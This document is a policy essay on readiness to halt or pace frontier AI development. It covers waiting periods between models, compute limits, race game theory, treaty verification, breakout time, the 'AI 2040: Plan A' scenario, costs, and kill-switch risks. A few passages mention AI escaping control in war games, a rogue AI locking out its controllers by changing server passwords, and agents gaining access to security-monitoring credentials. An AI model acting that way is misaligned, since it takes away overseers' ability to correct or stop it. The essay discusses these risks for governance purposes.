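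A compulsory wait between models would limit the feedback loop more directly. If every company had to observe Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for such research, the loop could repeat at most 26 times a year, however capable the models became. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would lower the limit to four to six times a year. Each round could still bring a large advance, and a company could keep using its older models in the meantime. But the wait would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the loop may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation within the company and society's ability to respond.

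Permission rules can work however fast AI advances, as long as developers ask before each step and officials can tell when a developer has taken one. The rules also delay safe work, and they give little protection if commercial pressure leads officials to approve everything.

### Slowing down before stopping

Pacing would give every other measure more time. If regulators held progress to twice today's pace, AI would advance during the ten-week process by as much as it now does in 20 weeks, instead of 100. One way to do this is to limit the compute that a company may use to make models more capable, as in the AI Futures Project's 5% proposal.

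Limiting compute will slow AI research sharply if useful experiments are large, but much less if artificial researchers can learn enough from small ones. A fast takeoff is also more likely in the second case, so compute limits may be weakest when governments need them most. Regulators should combine them with waiting periods, whose effect doesn't depend on the size of experiments.

### When would only a halt already in force do?

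Suppose a trigger fires when a catastrophically dangerous model is two years away at today's pace of research. The time left depends on how fast research is going by then.

| Pace compared with today | Time left | Ten-week process | Five-day process | Most useful measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | In time | In time | Early trigger, pacing |
| 3 times | 8 months | In time | In time | Early trigger, pacing |
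| 10 times | 10 weeks | Almost no margin | In time | Advance decision, permission rule |
| 100 times | 1 week | Too late | Two days to spare | Permission rule already in force |

If AI progress exceeded about 150 times today's pace, even the five-day process would be too slow, and only restrictions already in force could stop development in time. The same would be true at lower speeds if the trigger fired later, for example because a company hid its progress or didn't recognise it.

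The fastest scenarios are possible, but the available evidence doesn't suggest they are the most likely. Even in Chan, Winter and colleagues' model, which leaves out most frictions, the pace of AI progress takes more than seven months to rise from twice today's to ten times today's. A prepared government could act in that time if it had evaluators inside the companies. Someone who expects a sudden discovery to multiply the pace within days has good reason to want a halt now, because preparation would not protect against that.

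Waiting until AI can do research by itself would also make a halt harder to maintain. Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective. He adds that companies may have especially strong incentives to build such systems, because their danger is less apparent than that of a model that can cause harm directly.

A permanent restriction could be much narrower than a halt to all frontier training. Clymer and colleagues cite a 2024 call by international scientists for a rule that no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. Governments would have to define approval carefully, since a person who clicks "yes" without understanding the work adds little safety. But a ban on fully autonomous AI research would probably have stopped very little of Anthropic's work in August 2026, when Claude did none of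 the company's measured research entirely by itself.

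## Would rivals trust each other to halt?

A ban on fully autonomous AI research, like any other halt, would bind only the countries that enforced it. If the United States prepared a halt but left open whether to use it, Chinese leaders would know that the country could halt development but not whether it would. That would give them little more reason to slow their own developers than they already had. The preparation also wouldn't deter them from racing ahead, because it includes no penalty for doing so.

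A binding promise to halt would reassure a rival more than readiness alone, but it would lose much of the appeal of readiness, because a government that has promised to stop at a certain point cannot wait for better evidence when it gets there. A promise that let the government change its mind would keep that option but commit it to little.

A conditional promise, like Anthropic's offer to join a pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, avoids part of this conflict. A government could promise to halt if its rival does and remain free to decide whether to propose a halt. It would give up flexibility only once both had stopped, and even then a treaty could let it withdraw. Whether a rival believes such a promise depends on what each side would gain by breaking it.

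### A race in numbers

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. One country's leaders put the risk of human extinction at 50% if they build it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. They also prefer a world led by their own country to one led by the rival.

Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on those worlds, but adding some shows when restraint makes sense. In this example, each side values extinction at 0, a world led by its own country at 1, and a world led by its rival at v. The example also assumes that the outcome is worth halfway between 1 and v if neither side rushes, and that each has an even chance of finishing first if both do.

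| Who rushes | Expected value | If v = 0.5 | If v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Only their own country | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | (0.5 + 0.4v)/2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival | 0.4v | 0.2 | 0 |

When v is 0.5, the leaders do better to rush if the rival rushes (0.35, against 0.2 for holding back) and to hold back if the rival holds back (0.675, against 0.5 for rushing). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If both countries rank the outcomes this way, neither gains by breaking a halt that the other is keeping.

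When v is 0, a world led by the rival is as bad as extinction. Each country then does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither rushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and with these numbers the stag hunt becomes one when v falls below one ninth.

Even in a stag hunt, leaders need some confidence that the rival will hold back. When v is 0.5, they should hold back if they think the rival is at least 46% likely to do so. When v is 0.2, the threshold is 84%. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will race has good reason to race too.

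He also describes a more hopeful case, in which a second reckless project adds to the danger of the first. Suppose both countries finish a system and the two systems could fail independently. Humanity then survives only if both are safe, which has a 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, chance of happening. When v is 0.5, joining the race is worth 0.15 and staying out is worth 0.2, so the leaders should hold back even if the rival rushes.

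### When leaders misjudge the danger

All of this depends on what leaders believe, and they may be wrong. Suppose v is 0.5 but the leaders put the risk from their own project at 30% when it is 50%. Rushing alone looks worth 0.7 to them, more than the 0.675 from mutual restraint, so they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they are really in a stag hunt.

Leaders who see no danger would value rushing alone at 1, and either a race or mutual restraint at 0.75. They would rush whatever the rival did, and would have no reason to sign a deal that bound everyone, since it would only delay the benefits. Carlsmith points out that this is worse than either game, because in a prisoner's dilemma both players at least want an agreement.

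In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, says Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects the United States to take the danger more seriously, but to be tempted to continue because it is ahead. Sharing evidence about the risk may therefore have to come before negotiating over inspectors.

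### What verification changes

Verification makes cheating less attractive because a country that gets caught loses its head start. If the rival notices in time to rejoin the race on equal terms, the cheater gets the value of a race between both countries. In the prisoner's dilemma with v at 0, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. For the leaders who put their own risk at 30%, the threshold is 10%. Even certain detection would not deter leaders who see no danger, so they would have to face another penalty, such as sanctions.

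A country that keeps its word will want much better odds than 20%, since it does very badly if the other side cheats unnoticed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four checks:

- The country has accurately described the large computing jobs it declared.
- Those jobs follow the rules.
- Its declared data centres aren't running other large jobs.
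- It has no hidden data centres.

A sensible cheater would target the weakest check, so the system is only about as reliable as that check. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | States may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
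| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work and repeat parts of it on trusted chips | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
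| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The verification layers that rely on people could start with fairly little preparation. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Verifying a halt agreed in the next year would therefore depend mainly on inspectors, informants and spies.

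If three layers of verification each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and failed independently, together they would expose 87.5% of violations. But staffing a secret project with a few loyal people would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, so the true figure would be lower. The methods are also designed to catch projects that use thousands of chips for months and could miss much smaller ones.

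Inspectors will sometimes find suspicious evidence that doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly tough responses: asking for an explanation, investigating further, demanding more intrusive checks, temporarily pausing a cluster, and imposing partial penalties. This is sensible because a country whose only response was to leave the agreement would probably ignore minor violations.

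Governments can develop the technical layers of verification without agreeing to halt anything. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department's AI testing body to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes, test hardware and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Its recommendations also include extending America's lead in AI, so even people who want to stay ahead of China can see a use for verification.

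### What nuclear inspectors could count

The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other when they signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. They agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors watch. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American inspectors started work in July 1988 and conducted 452 inspections, while their agency escorted 270 foreign teams at sites in the United States and western Europe. Each country also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants.

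*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that, under this treaty and its successors, each side declared where its missiles were, and inspectors mostly counted and measured them. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and, presumably, spies to look for secret ones.

Inspectors could count chips in much the same way. But while a missile's length helps inspectors identify its type, they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. The nuclear methods would therefore work best if countries destroyed their chips, switched them off or disconnected them. Inspection would be harder if the chips could keep running existing models.

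The Biological Weapons Convention, a Cold War agreement with no effective way of checking compliance, didn't stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret weapons programme for years. But finding a violation doesn't end it. The United States raised concerns about Russian violations of the INF Treaty from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

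### Breakout time

Catching a cheat is useful only if there is still time to respond. Breakout time is how long a country would need to get from what an agreement allows to what it forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. An AI agreement would similarly have to keep each side far enough from a forbidden capability for the others to notice cheating, agree on a response and carry it out.

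A country could cheat with hidden chips and rely on better algorithms to make up for having so few. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the compute of a developer that has stopped would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten both times. The project would still have to get from the old frontier to the forbidden capability, so breakout takes longer if the halt starts well before that point.

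A country could also expel the inspectors and use all its chips openly. Other countries would know at once, but they might have very little time to respond. Kokotajlo gives the example of countries that agree to stop in 2029, when they are a year away from superintelligence, but keep building data centres. By 2033 they might be only a month away.

To preserve breakout time, countries would have to limit their chips or keep lowering the level of AI they allow. They should also leave a wide margin, because breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for a bomb. A better model can help build the next one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help enrich more uranium. Countries that aim for three years and get one can probably still respond, but they may not be able to if they aim for one year and get four months.

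### Has rivalry already ruled out a halt?

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, thinks the world has lost the political ability to halt AI development. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he asks whether Washington would accept a freeze it couldn't confirm, or whether Beijing would stop while American companies were ahead. He argues that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, was making advanced phone chips within a year of the United States restricting chip exports.

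Amir prefers restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a person to authorise lethal force and setting up crisis hotlines between major powers. These are good ideas, but they would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. His chip example shows that China will work around controls imposed by a rival, but it is weak evidence about controls that both countries want. He also understates how much frontier training depends on large, visible data centres. His political argument is stronger, because no inspection system can help while President Trump refuses to slow down.

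### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed answer to this scepticism on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan is mostly to pace AI development. AI continues to improve under joint limits until the mid-2030s, then pauses at about the level of top human experts while researchers work on safety.

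The plan assumes each country will cheat if it can. The two governments take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones, and put them in data centres that both can audit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare.

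The project calculates that a secret effort with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. At the rate of progress Carlsmith uses, the secret effort would match the paused developers' starting point in about four years. Both estimates could be right if the later steps are slow, but *Additional Research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects. A decade is too optimistic for a government to rely on.

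Kokotajlo thinks China and the United States could both have reasons to sign. China would no longer risk losing the race, and it would learn American methods because developers would have to publish their research. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms but lock in its lead in chips. Both would reduce the risk of war, and of a company or politician using superintelligence to seize power.

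These reasons depend on who is ahead. One of the plan's authors concedes, in a reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, that China would have less reason to want the deal if it caught up, though the United States would have more. If only the country that is behind wants a deal, there will never be one. For both to want it, they would have to be afraid of losing the race at the same time, or fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

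To preserve breakout time, Plan A would let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Chips could stop working unless the rival kept sending them codes, or countries could build abroad, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. But a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that this makes the threat less credible than nuclear retaliation, because a government might tolerate cheating to save its economy. Kokotajlo agrees that a government might do so if the rival's project seemed only moderately dangerous.

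Like a halt that nobody has promised to use, this threat deters others only as far as they believe a government would carry it out. Davidson would instead stop the growth in computing power and let algorithms improve. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable, but points out that governments can destroy chips but cannot uninvent algorithms. For a halt lasting only a few years, limiting new data centres seems safer, since it would not depend on anyone being willing to wreck their own economy.

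Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no such system removes the need for trust. Each country would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the other's first declaration of its chips. It would also have to believe that the other side wasn't using inspections to spy. Monitoring also cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or the balance of power change. The New START nuclear treaty expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

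Carlsmith argues that even if inspectors could account for nearly every chip, each country might suspect the other of secretly improving its algorithms, and secretly improve its own in response. Carlsmith also argues that restarting development would be difficult, because a developer would have to show international inspectors why its next model was safe, and American officials would expect any secrets in that safety case to reach China. Plan A avoids this by making the research public, but the United States then loses its lead in algorithms. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building catastrophically dangerous AI.

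The plan puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. In about 100 war games the project has run, the United States and China quite often agreed to shut down AI, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent system had escaped control. This is weak evidence about real governments, but it supports preparing verification before anyone wants a deal. Chip smuggling makes that preparation more urgent, because a government that has lost track of its own chips cannot prove it is keeping an agreement.

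Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI also propose starting with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories ask for an international effort but do not say which countries should join first. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because its developers copy so much from American ones. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effect would be.

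### Could companies agree among themselves?

A law can bind all the companies in one country, which gives them a way out of the race that countries lack. A domestic regulator can also inspect each company's secrets without competing against it, much as the FAA certifies aircraft without building any. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about domestic rules than about international ones.

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators asked companies not to wait for such a law. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it together, and third parties would verify compliance. The five, who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, said that AI was likely to advance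 faster than governments could act, but that the framework should not replace government action.

Bores and colleagues let the companies decide the pace, the verifier and the penalties. They also don't mention antitrust law, although joint negotiation is the part of their proposal most likely to violate it. Alaga and Schuett suggested that each developer make its own commitment without discussing it with rivals, which is hard to combine with a negotiated framework. Under Supreme Court precedent, a state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts a policy and actively supervises what they do, and a letter from legislators does neither.

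Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would lower the antitrust risk, but it would not stop private lawsuits or bind the European Commission. Companies have much more freedom to lobby together for a law that slows them all down. Such a law would also cover a developer that sees no danger and refuses to negotiate.

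## What would readiness cost, and could it do harm?

A law that can slow every developer costs money even if nobody uses it. The government has to pay for staff and inspectors, and companies have to write reports and perhaps redesign chips. A halt would cost far more, because it would leave data centres idle and alarm investors.

### What would it cost to get ready?

| Part of readiness | Published estimate |
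|---|---|
| Officials to run checks on exported chips | $12 million over 2026–2031 |
| 25 technical experts | $45 million over 2026–2031 |
| Company reports on training runs and clusters | 5,000 hours a year for about 15 companies |
| Inspectors at data centres | None |
| Chip redesign | None |
| Lost sales | None |

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more staff at about $240,000 each a year. Its *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) allows about $390,000 a year for each technical expert at the department's export-control bureau. At that rate, a thousand inspectors would cost about $390 million a year, less than the price of the chips in one cluster of 20,000 H100s.

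Reporting would also take little work. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never finalized would have required companies to report every quarter on their large training runs and clusters, including their plans for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). The government's estimate of 5,000 hours, cited by the technology trade group CCIA (2024), comes to about 83 hours per report. That is two weeks' work for one person, which is more than the single email that Winter and Bullock describe. CCIA called the quarterly schedule too heavy and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. Annual reports might be enough for industry statistics, but they would be of little use for a halt because a frontier training run can start and finish in three months.

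Nobody has published a good estimate of what redesigning chips would cost. The Congressional Budget Office left this cost out because companies have no legal right to an export licence, so the conditions on one don't count as a government-imposed burden. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment telling the Commerce Department to analyse what chip security mechanisms might cost, which suggests that the department had not done so. The extra circuits would probably be cheap, since even Petrie's ten thousand security blocks would fill only 0.5% of an H100. Engineering, testing and any delay to a new generation of chips could cost much more.

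Lost sales could be the largest cost. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, questions whether any foreign government would run American AI agents knowing that their developer must be able to shut them down remotely, and says Europe is already looking for alternatives to American technology. If such a rule cost American companies 1% of $100 billion in annual foreign sales, they would lose $1 billion a year, over 80 times what the Chip Security Act would cost the government in six years. They might lose almost nothing if buyers had no comparable product to switch to.

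Records, expert staff and inspectors would therefore cost perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year. Controls built into chips might cost billions, and a government shouldn't commit to them before someone has worked out the cost.

### What would a halt cost?

The direct cost of a halt is idle equipment. At about $31,000 for each H100, the world's AI chips in late 2025 were worth very roughly $490 billion, or about $8 billion a month over a five-year life. A halt that idled half of them would have wasted about $4 billion a month at first. The figure would be higher today because there are more chips. Developers could recover some of this by renting out the idle chips for inference.

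The effect on investors is harder to estimate and could be much larger. A halt that still allowed inference would protect AI companies' current income but not the growth their shareholders and lenders are counting on. In South Korea, fear of slower data-centre building was enough to trigger the stock market's circuit breaker in November 2026.

There is no official estimate of what a halt would do to output or jobs. A two-week stop would probably cost little beyond the idle chips, as long as investors believed it would end on time. A stop of a year or more could leave companies unable to repay their debts, and chipmakers and builders would lose orders. Customers would have to wait for better AI services.

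These costs matter for readiness because a leader who expects a halt to cause a crash will hesitate to order one. Governments should include finance ministries and central banks in their planning, and decide in advance how to announce a halt and which companies, if any, to lend to. None of the bills on halting AI development now before Congress covers this planning.

### Could better design prevent the harms?

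In the option-value formula, the harm from wrongful use can outweigh the benefits of readiness even if the machinery is free. Critics also point to several harms that could occur without misuse. The table ranks the objections from easiest to hardest to address through better design.

| Objection | Best remedy | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities would jump after a halt | Raise limits in steps | Better methods would still accumulate |
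| A halt would be too easy to order | Short orders that lapse unless renewed | Officials might keep renewing them |
| Attackers could use the stop function | Stop work at data centres, not inside chips | Hidden chips would be out of reach |
| Officials could abuse the power | Published standards and quick court review | An international body would have no neutral referee |
| Developers and states would race or stockpile | An early register and a cut-off date in the past | Rival states could ignore both |
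| Readiness would replace action | Public deadlines | Governments might still never act |

### A jump after the halt

The jump in capability that Alaga and Schuett warn about would come from an overhang, meaning chips and methods that pile up unused during a halt. If potential effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year, the first models after a two-year halt could use 225 times as much as the last models before it. Developers would end up no further ahead than if they had never stopped, but they would get there suddenly, with less time to study intermediate models.

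AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for such a jump. First, the limit has to end suddenly or developers have to evade it. Second, developers have to be able to catch up with where they would have been without the limit. The first condition depends on politics. A limit could end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a rival. The second probably holds only in part, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and they would also lose revenue, investment and staff during a halt.

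Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked for examples of overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found one partial case. The land speed record rose little between 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and 1963. During that time, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, though it didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

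A reader commenting on Heninger's post suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example, since the United States built aircraft carriers very rapidly after them. Heninger replied that the data were unreliable and that only the American navy, and perhaps the Italian, seemed to fit. Another reader pointed out that the United States built the carriers because it was at war.

This history is mildly reassuring, but governments have rarely stopped a technology while its main input kept improving quickly. Heninger also expects a halt to weaken demand for AI chips and so slow their progress, but demand is less likely to weaken if people can keep running existing models. A halt that allows inference is cheaper and easier to order, but it also sustains chip production and makes the overhang larger.

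Better design can deal with much of this. AI Impacts advises governments to plan what follows a limit, or to raise the limit gradually. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes that slowdowns take developers slowly through the range of capabilities where work on reducing risk achieves most. A halt that ended with a leap across that range would defeat this purpose. Readiness makes a sudden end less likely, because a halt with a clear legal basis is harder to overturn in court and officials can plan how the halt will end before it starts.

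### A halt that is too easy to order

Preparing the means to halt AI development removes some of the practical obstacles that now make officials hesitate. A government that can stop every developer in a day may do so after one frightening news report.

A halt might also continue after the reasons for it are gone. Heninger argues that temporary bans tend to be extended, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to end, while the industry has less money and influence. Even the short gene-splicing moratorium of 1974 left stricter rules in place. This tendency reduces the risk of a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a halt ends, but it also makes a mistaken halt harder to end.

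A law can make a halt easy to start and hard to prolong. One official could stop work for a few days, a court or a second agency would have to approve anything longer, and only the legislature could extend it beyond a few months. This would still allow the quick action needed in a fast takeoff. But extensions can become routine, particularly if officials fear being blamed for a disaster more than for a delay.

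### A switch that attackers could use

Nvidia objects to any built-in function for disabling its chips remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such functions "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and points out that its processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia accepts software that can track or wipe a device if the user chooses to have it.

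Nvidia and CyberScoop cite the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping the ability to decrypt them. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. CyberScoop concedes that the comparison has limits, because the Clipper Chip put private messages at risk, whereas a kill switch could make a system unavailable.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the company's statement in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) connects the two events. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and said American AI experts had revealed that the technology was mature, according to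 TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing may also have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. Even so, a control that only Washington could operate would confirm what Chinese officials already suspected, and they would have good reason to keep it out of their country.

Nvidia's warning is sound, but it applies to some designs much more than others. If chips accept remote "off" commands, an attacker who stole the key could shut them all down. If chips run on expiring licences, a stolen key would let somebody keep computing during a halt, but the greater danger would be an attack on the licensing system that stopped renewals for a week.

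Splitting the key makes commands harder to forge. Suppose any three of five keyholders must approve an order, and each has a 5% chance a year of losing their key to an attacker. If those losses are independent, the chance that an attacker obtains three keys in a year falls to about 0.1%. A flaw shared by the keyholders' equipment would make that chance much higher. Splitting the key does less to protect expiring licences, because an attacker could still block renewals by taking three keyholders offline.

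The safest choice is to leave hospital scanners and ordinary computers out of the scheme and to stop large training runs by requiring a person at the data centre to disconnect the cables. A hacker abroad could not easily trigger such a shutdown. However, the government would lose its best means of reaching hidden chips.

CyberScoop's objection to the AI Kill Switch Act is weaker. Developers can already cut off the models they host, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. The bill, whose mandatory shutdown function CyberScoop calls a backdoor, would add a government order and a duty to keep the function working. The location checks in the Chip Security Act cannot turn a chip off, although CyberScoop claims that bill would mandate a kill switch for chips. CyberScoop's better point is that banks, power grids and water systems are starting to rely on AI agents, so a mistaken or forged shutdown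 order could do real damage. Companies should therefore have to authenticate every order, and essential services should have a fallback.

Another critical article, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), dismisses as science fiction a scenario in which a rogue AI locks out its controllers by changing its servers' passwords. The scenario has been less far-fetched since OpenAI's agents gained access to credentials for the company's own security monitoring. It is a reason to keep a way of physically stopping an AI without needing a password.

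### Power in the wrong hands

A power to halt AI development could also be used to ruin a particular company. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed how quickly an official could act without a published standard. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the government could now stop a model from spreading, but had not settled who should decide, on what evidence, or how the public would know the decision was justified.

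Two days before that order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed limits on a power to block models. The power would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The law would also guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Those limits would suit a halt law too, although a list of four dangers would leave out any unforeseen ones.

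Amodei also runs a company that such rules might help. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation, comparing the proposal to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that it keeps cheaper generics off the market.

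The worry is reasonable, especially for rules on publishing weights, since some of Anthropic's competitors publish theirs and Anthropic does not. But a halt wouldn't necessarily favour the leaders. AI Impacts points out that a leading company can lose its advantage under a cap on training compute, because others catch up while it is held at the cap. Lawmakers could make favouritism less likely by applying the same compute threshold to everyone, publishing the evidence behind each order and giving courts a few days to review the order.

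Abuse is harder to prevent between countries than within one. Carlsmith says he worries most saliently that restraint could concentrate power. Domestic regulators trouble him less, but there is no neutral body to decide whether development stops or continues across countries. A halt might therefore end with all frontier work in a single international project, or with one country using overwhelming military power to impose its rules on the rest.

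He also warns against trying to stop every secret attempt to improve algorithms. The surveillance needed "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself", he writes, much more so than controls on chips. That is a good reason to focus readiness on chips and large data centres and not to monitor individual researchers, even though some improvements would then go unnoticed.

For international bodies, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent institutions, requiring transparency and setting their powers to expire. These safeguards work only while the most powerful members accept them, so an international halt authority is much riskier than a national one. Carlsmith adds that racing ahead could also concentrate power in a company or a government, and that a slower pace might leave more time to build checks and balances.

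### Racing and stockpiling before a halt

People who expect a halt have a reason to act before it begins. If a law gave six months' notice and exempted training runs already under way, a developer could finish a three-month run during the notice period and start another before it ended. Chip owners might also hide their chips from a register if they expected it to lead to confiscation.

On-chip controls would give buyers an especially strong incentive to stockpile, because a rule for new chips makes old ones more valuable to anyone who wants to avoid the controls. If the world's AI compute grows tenfold every two years, chips less than a year old always provide about two thirds of the total. A year's notice would therefore give buyers time to acquire more uncontrolled compute than the world had when the rule was announced.

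Besides covering runs already under way, a legislature could date any exemptions from the day the bill was introduced. It should also start the register well before any restrictions and promise owners fair payment if they later have to give up their chips. These measures only work on companies under its jurisdiction. A foreign government could still see preparation as a warning and buy or build as many chips as it can, so talks with rivals should begin before the controls do.

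### Does preparing replace acting?

Soares thinks the *Pacing the Frontier* statement understates the danger. It says that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed", while by his account experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He writes that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed immediately. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by thezvi, includes his full criticism.

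Soares also objects to the remedies. He doubts that security measures or oversight would restrain self-improving machines, and says that mentioning these remedies makes the problem look manageable by ordinary means. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He still calls the statement progress and welcomes its request for help.

The range of signatories suggests that people who disagree about halting can still build the means to do it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that it is prudent to build the trust and infrastructure for one. People who want to stop today need the same inspectors and chip records as people who may want to stop in three years.

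So readiness is of some use even to people who want a halt now, but it may still take up the political attention a halt would need. Amodei describes an example, though he doesn't present it as one. He writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, concentrated for years on measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, because nothing more seemed possible. He says these measures were not enough, and as of December 2026 no American official has clear power to stop a training run.

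This objection is the hardest to address through better design. Legislators could set dates for a working register, a first rehearsal and a first joint inspection with another country, and require a public report on each. Missed dates would show that a government was only talking about preparing. But a government could meet every date and still refuse to order a halt when the evidence called for one.
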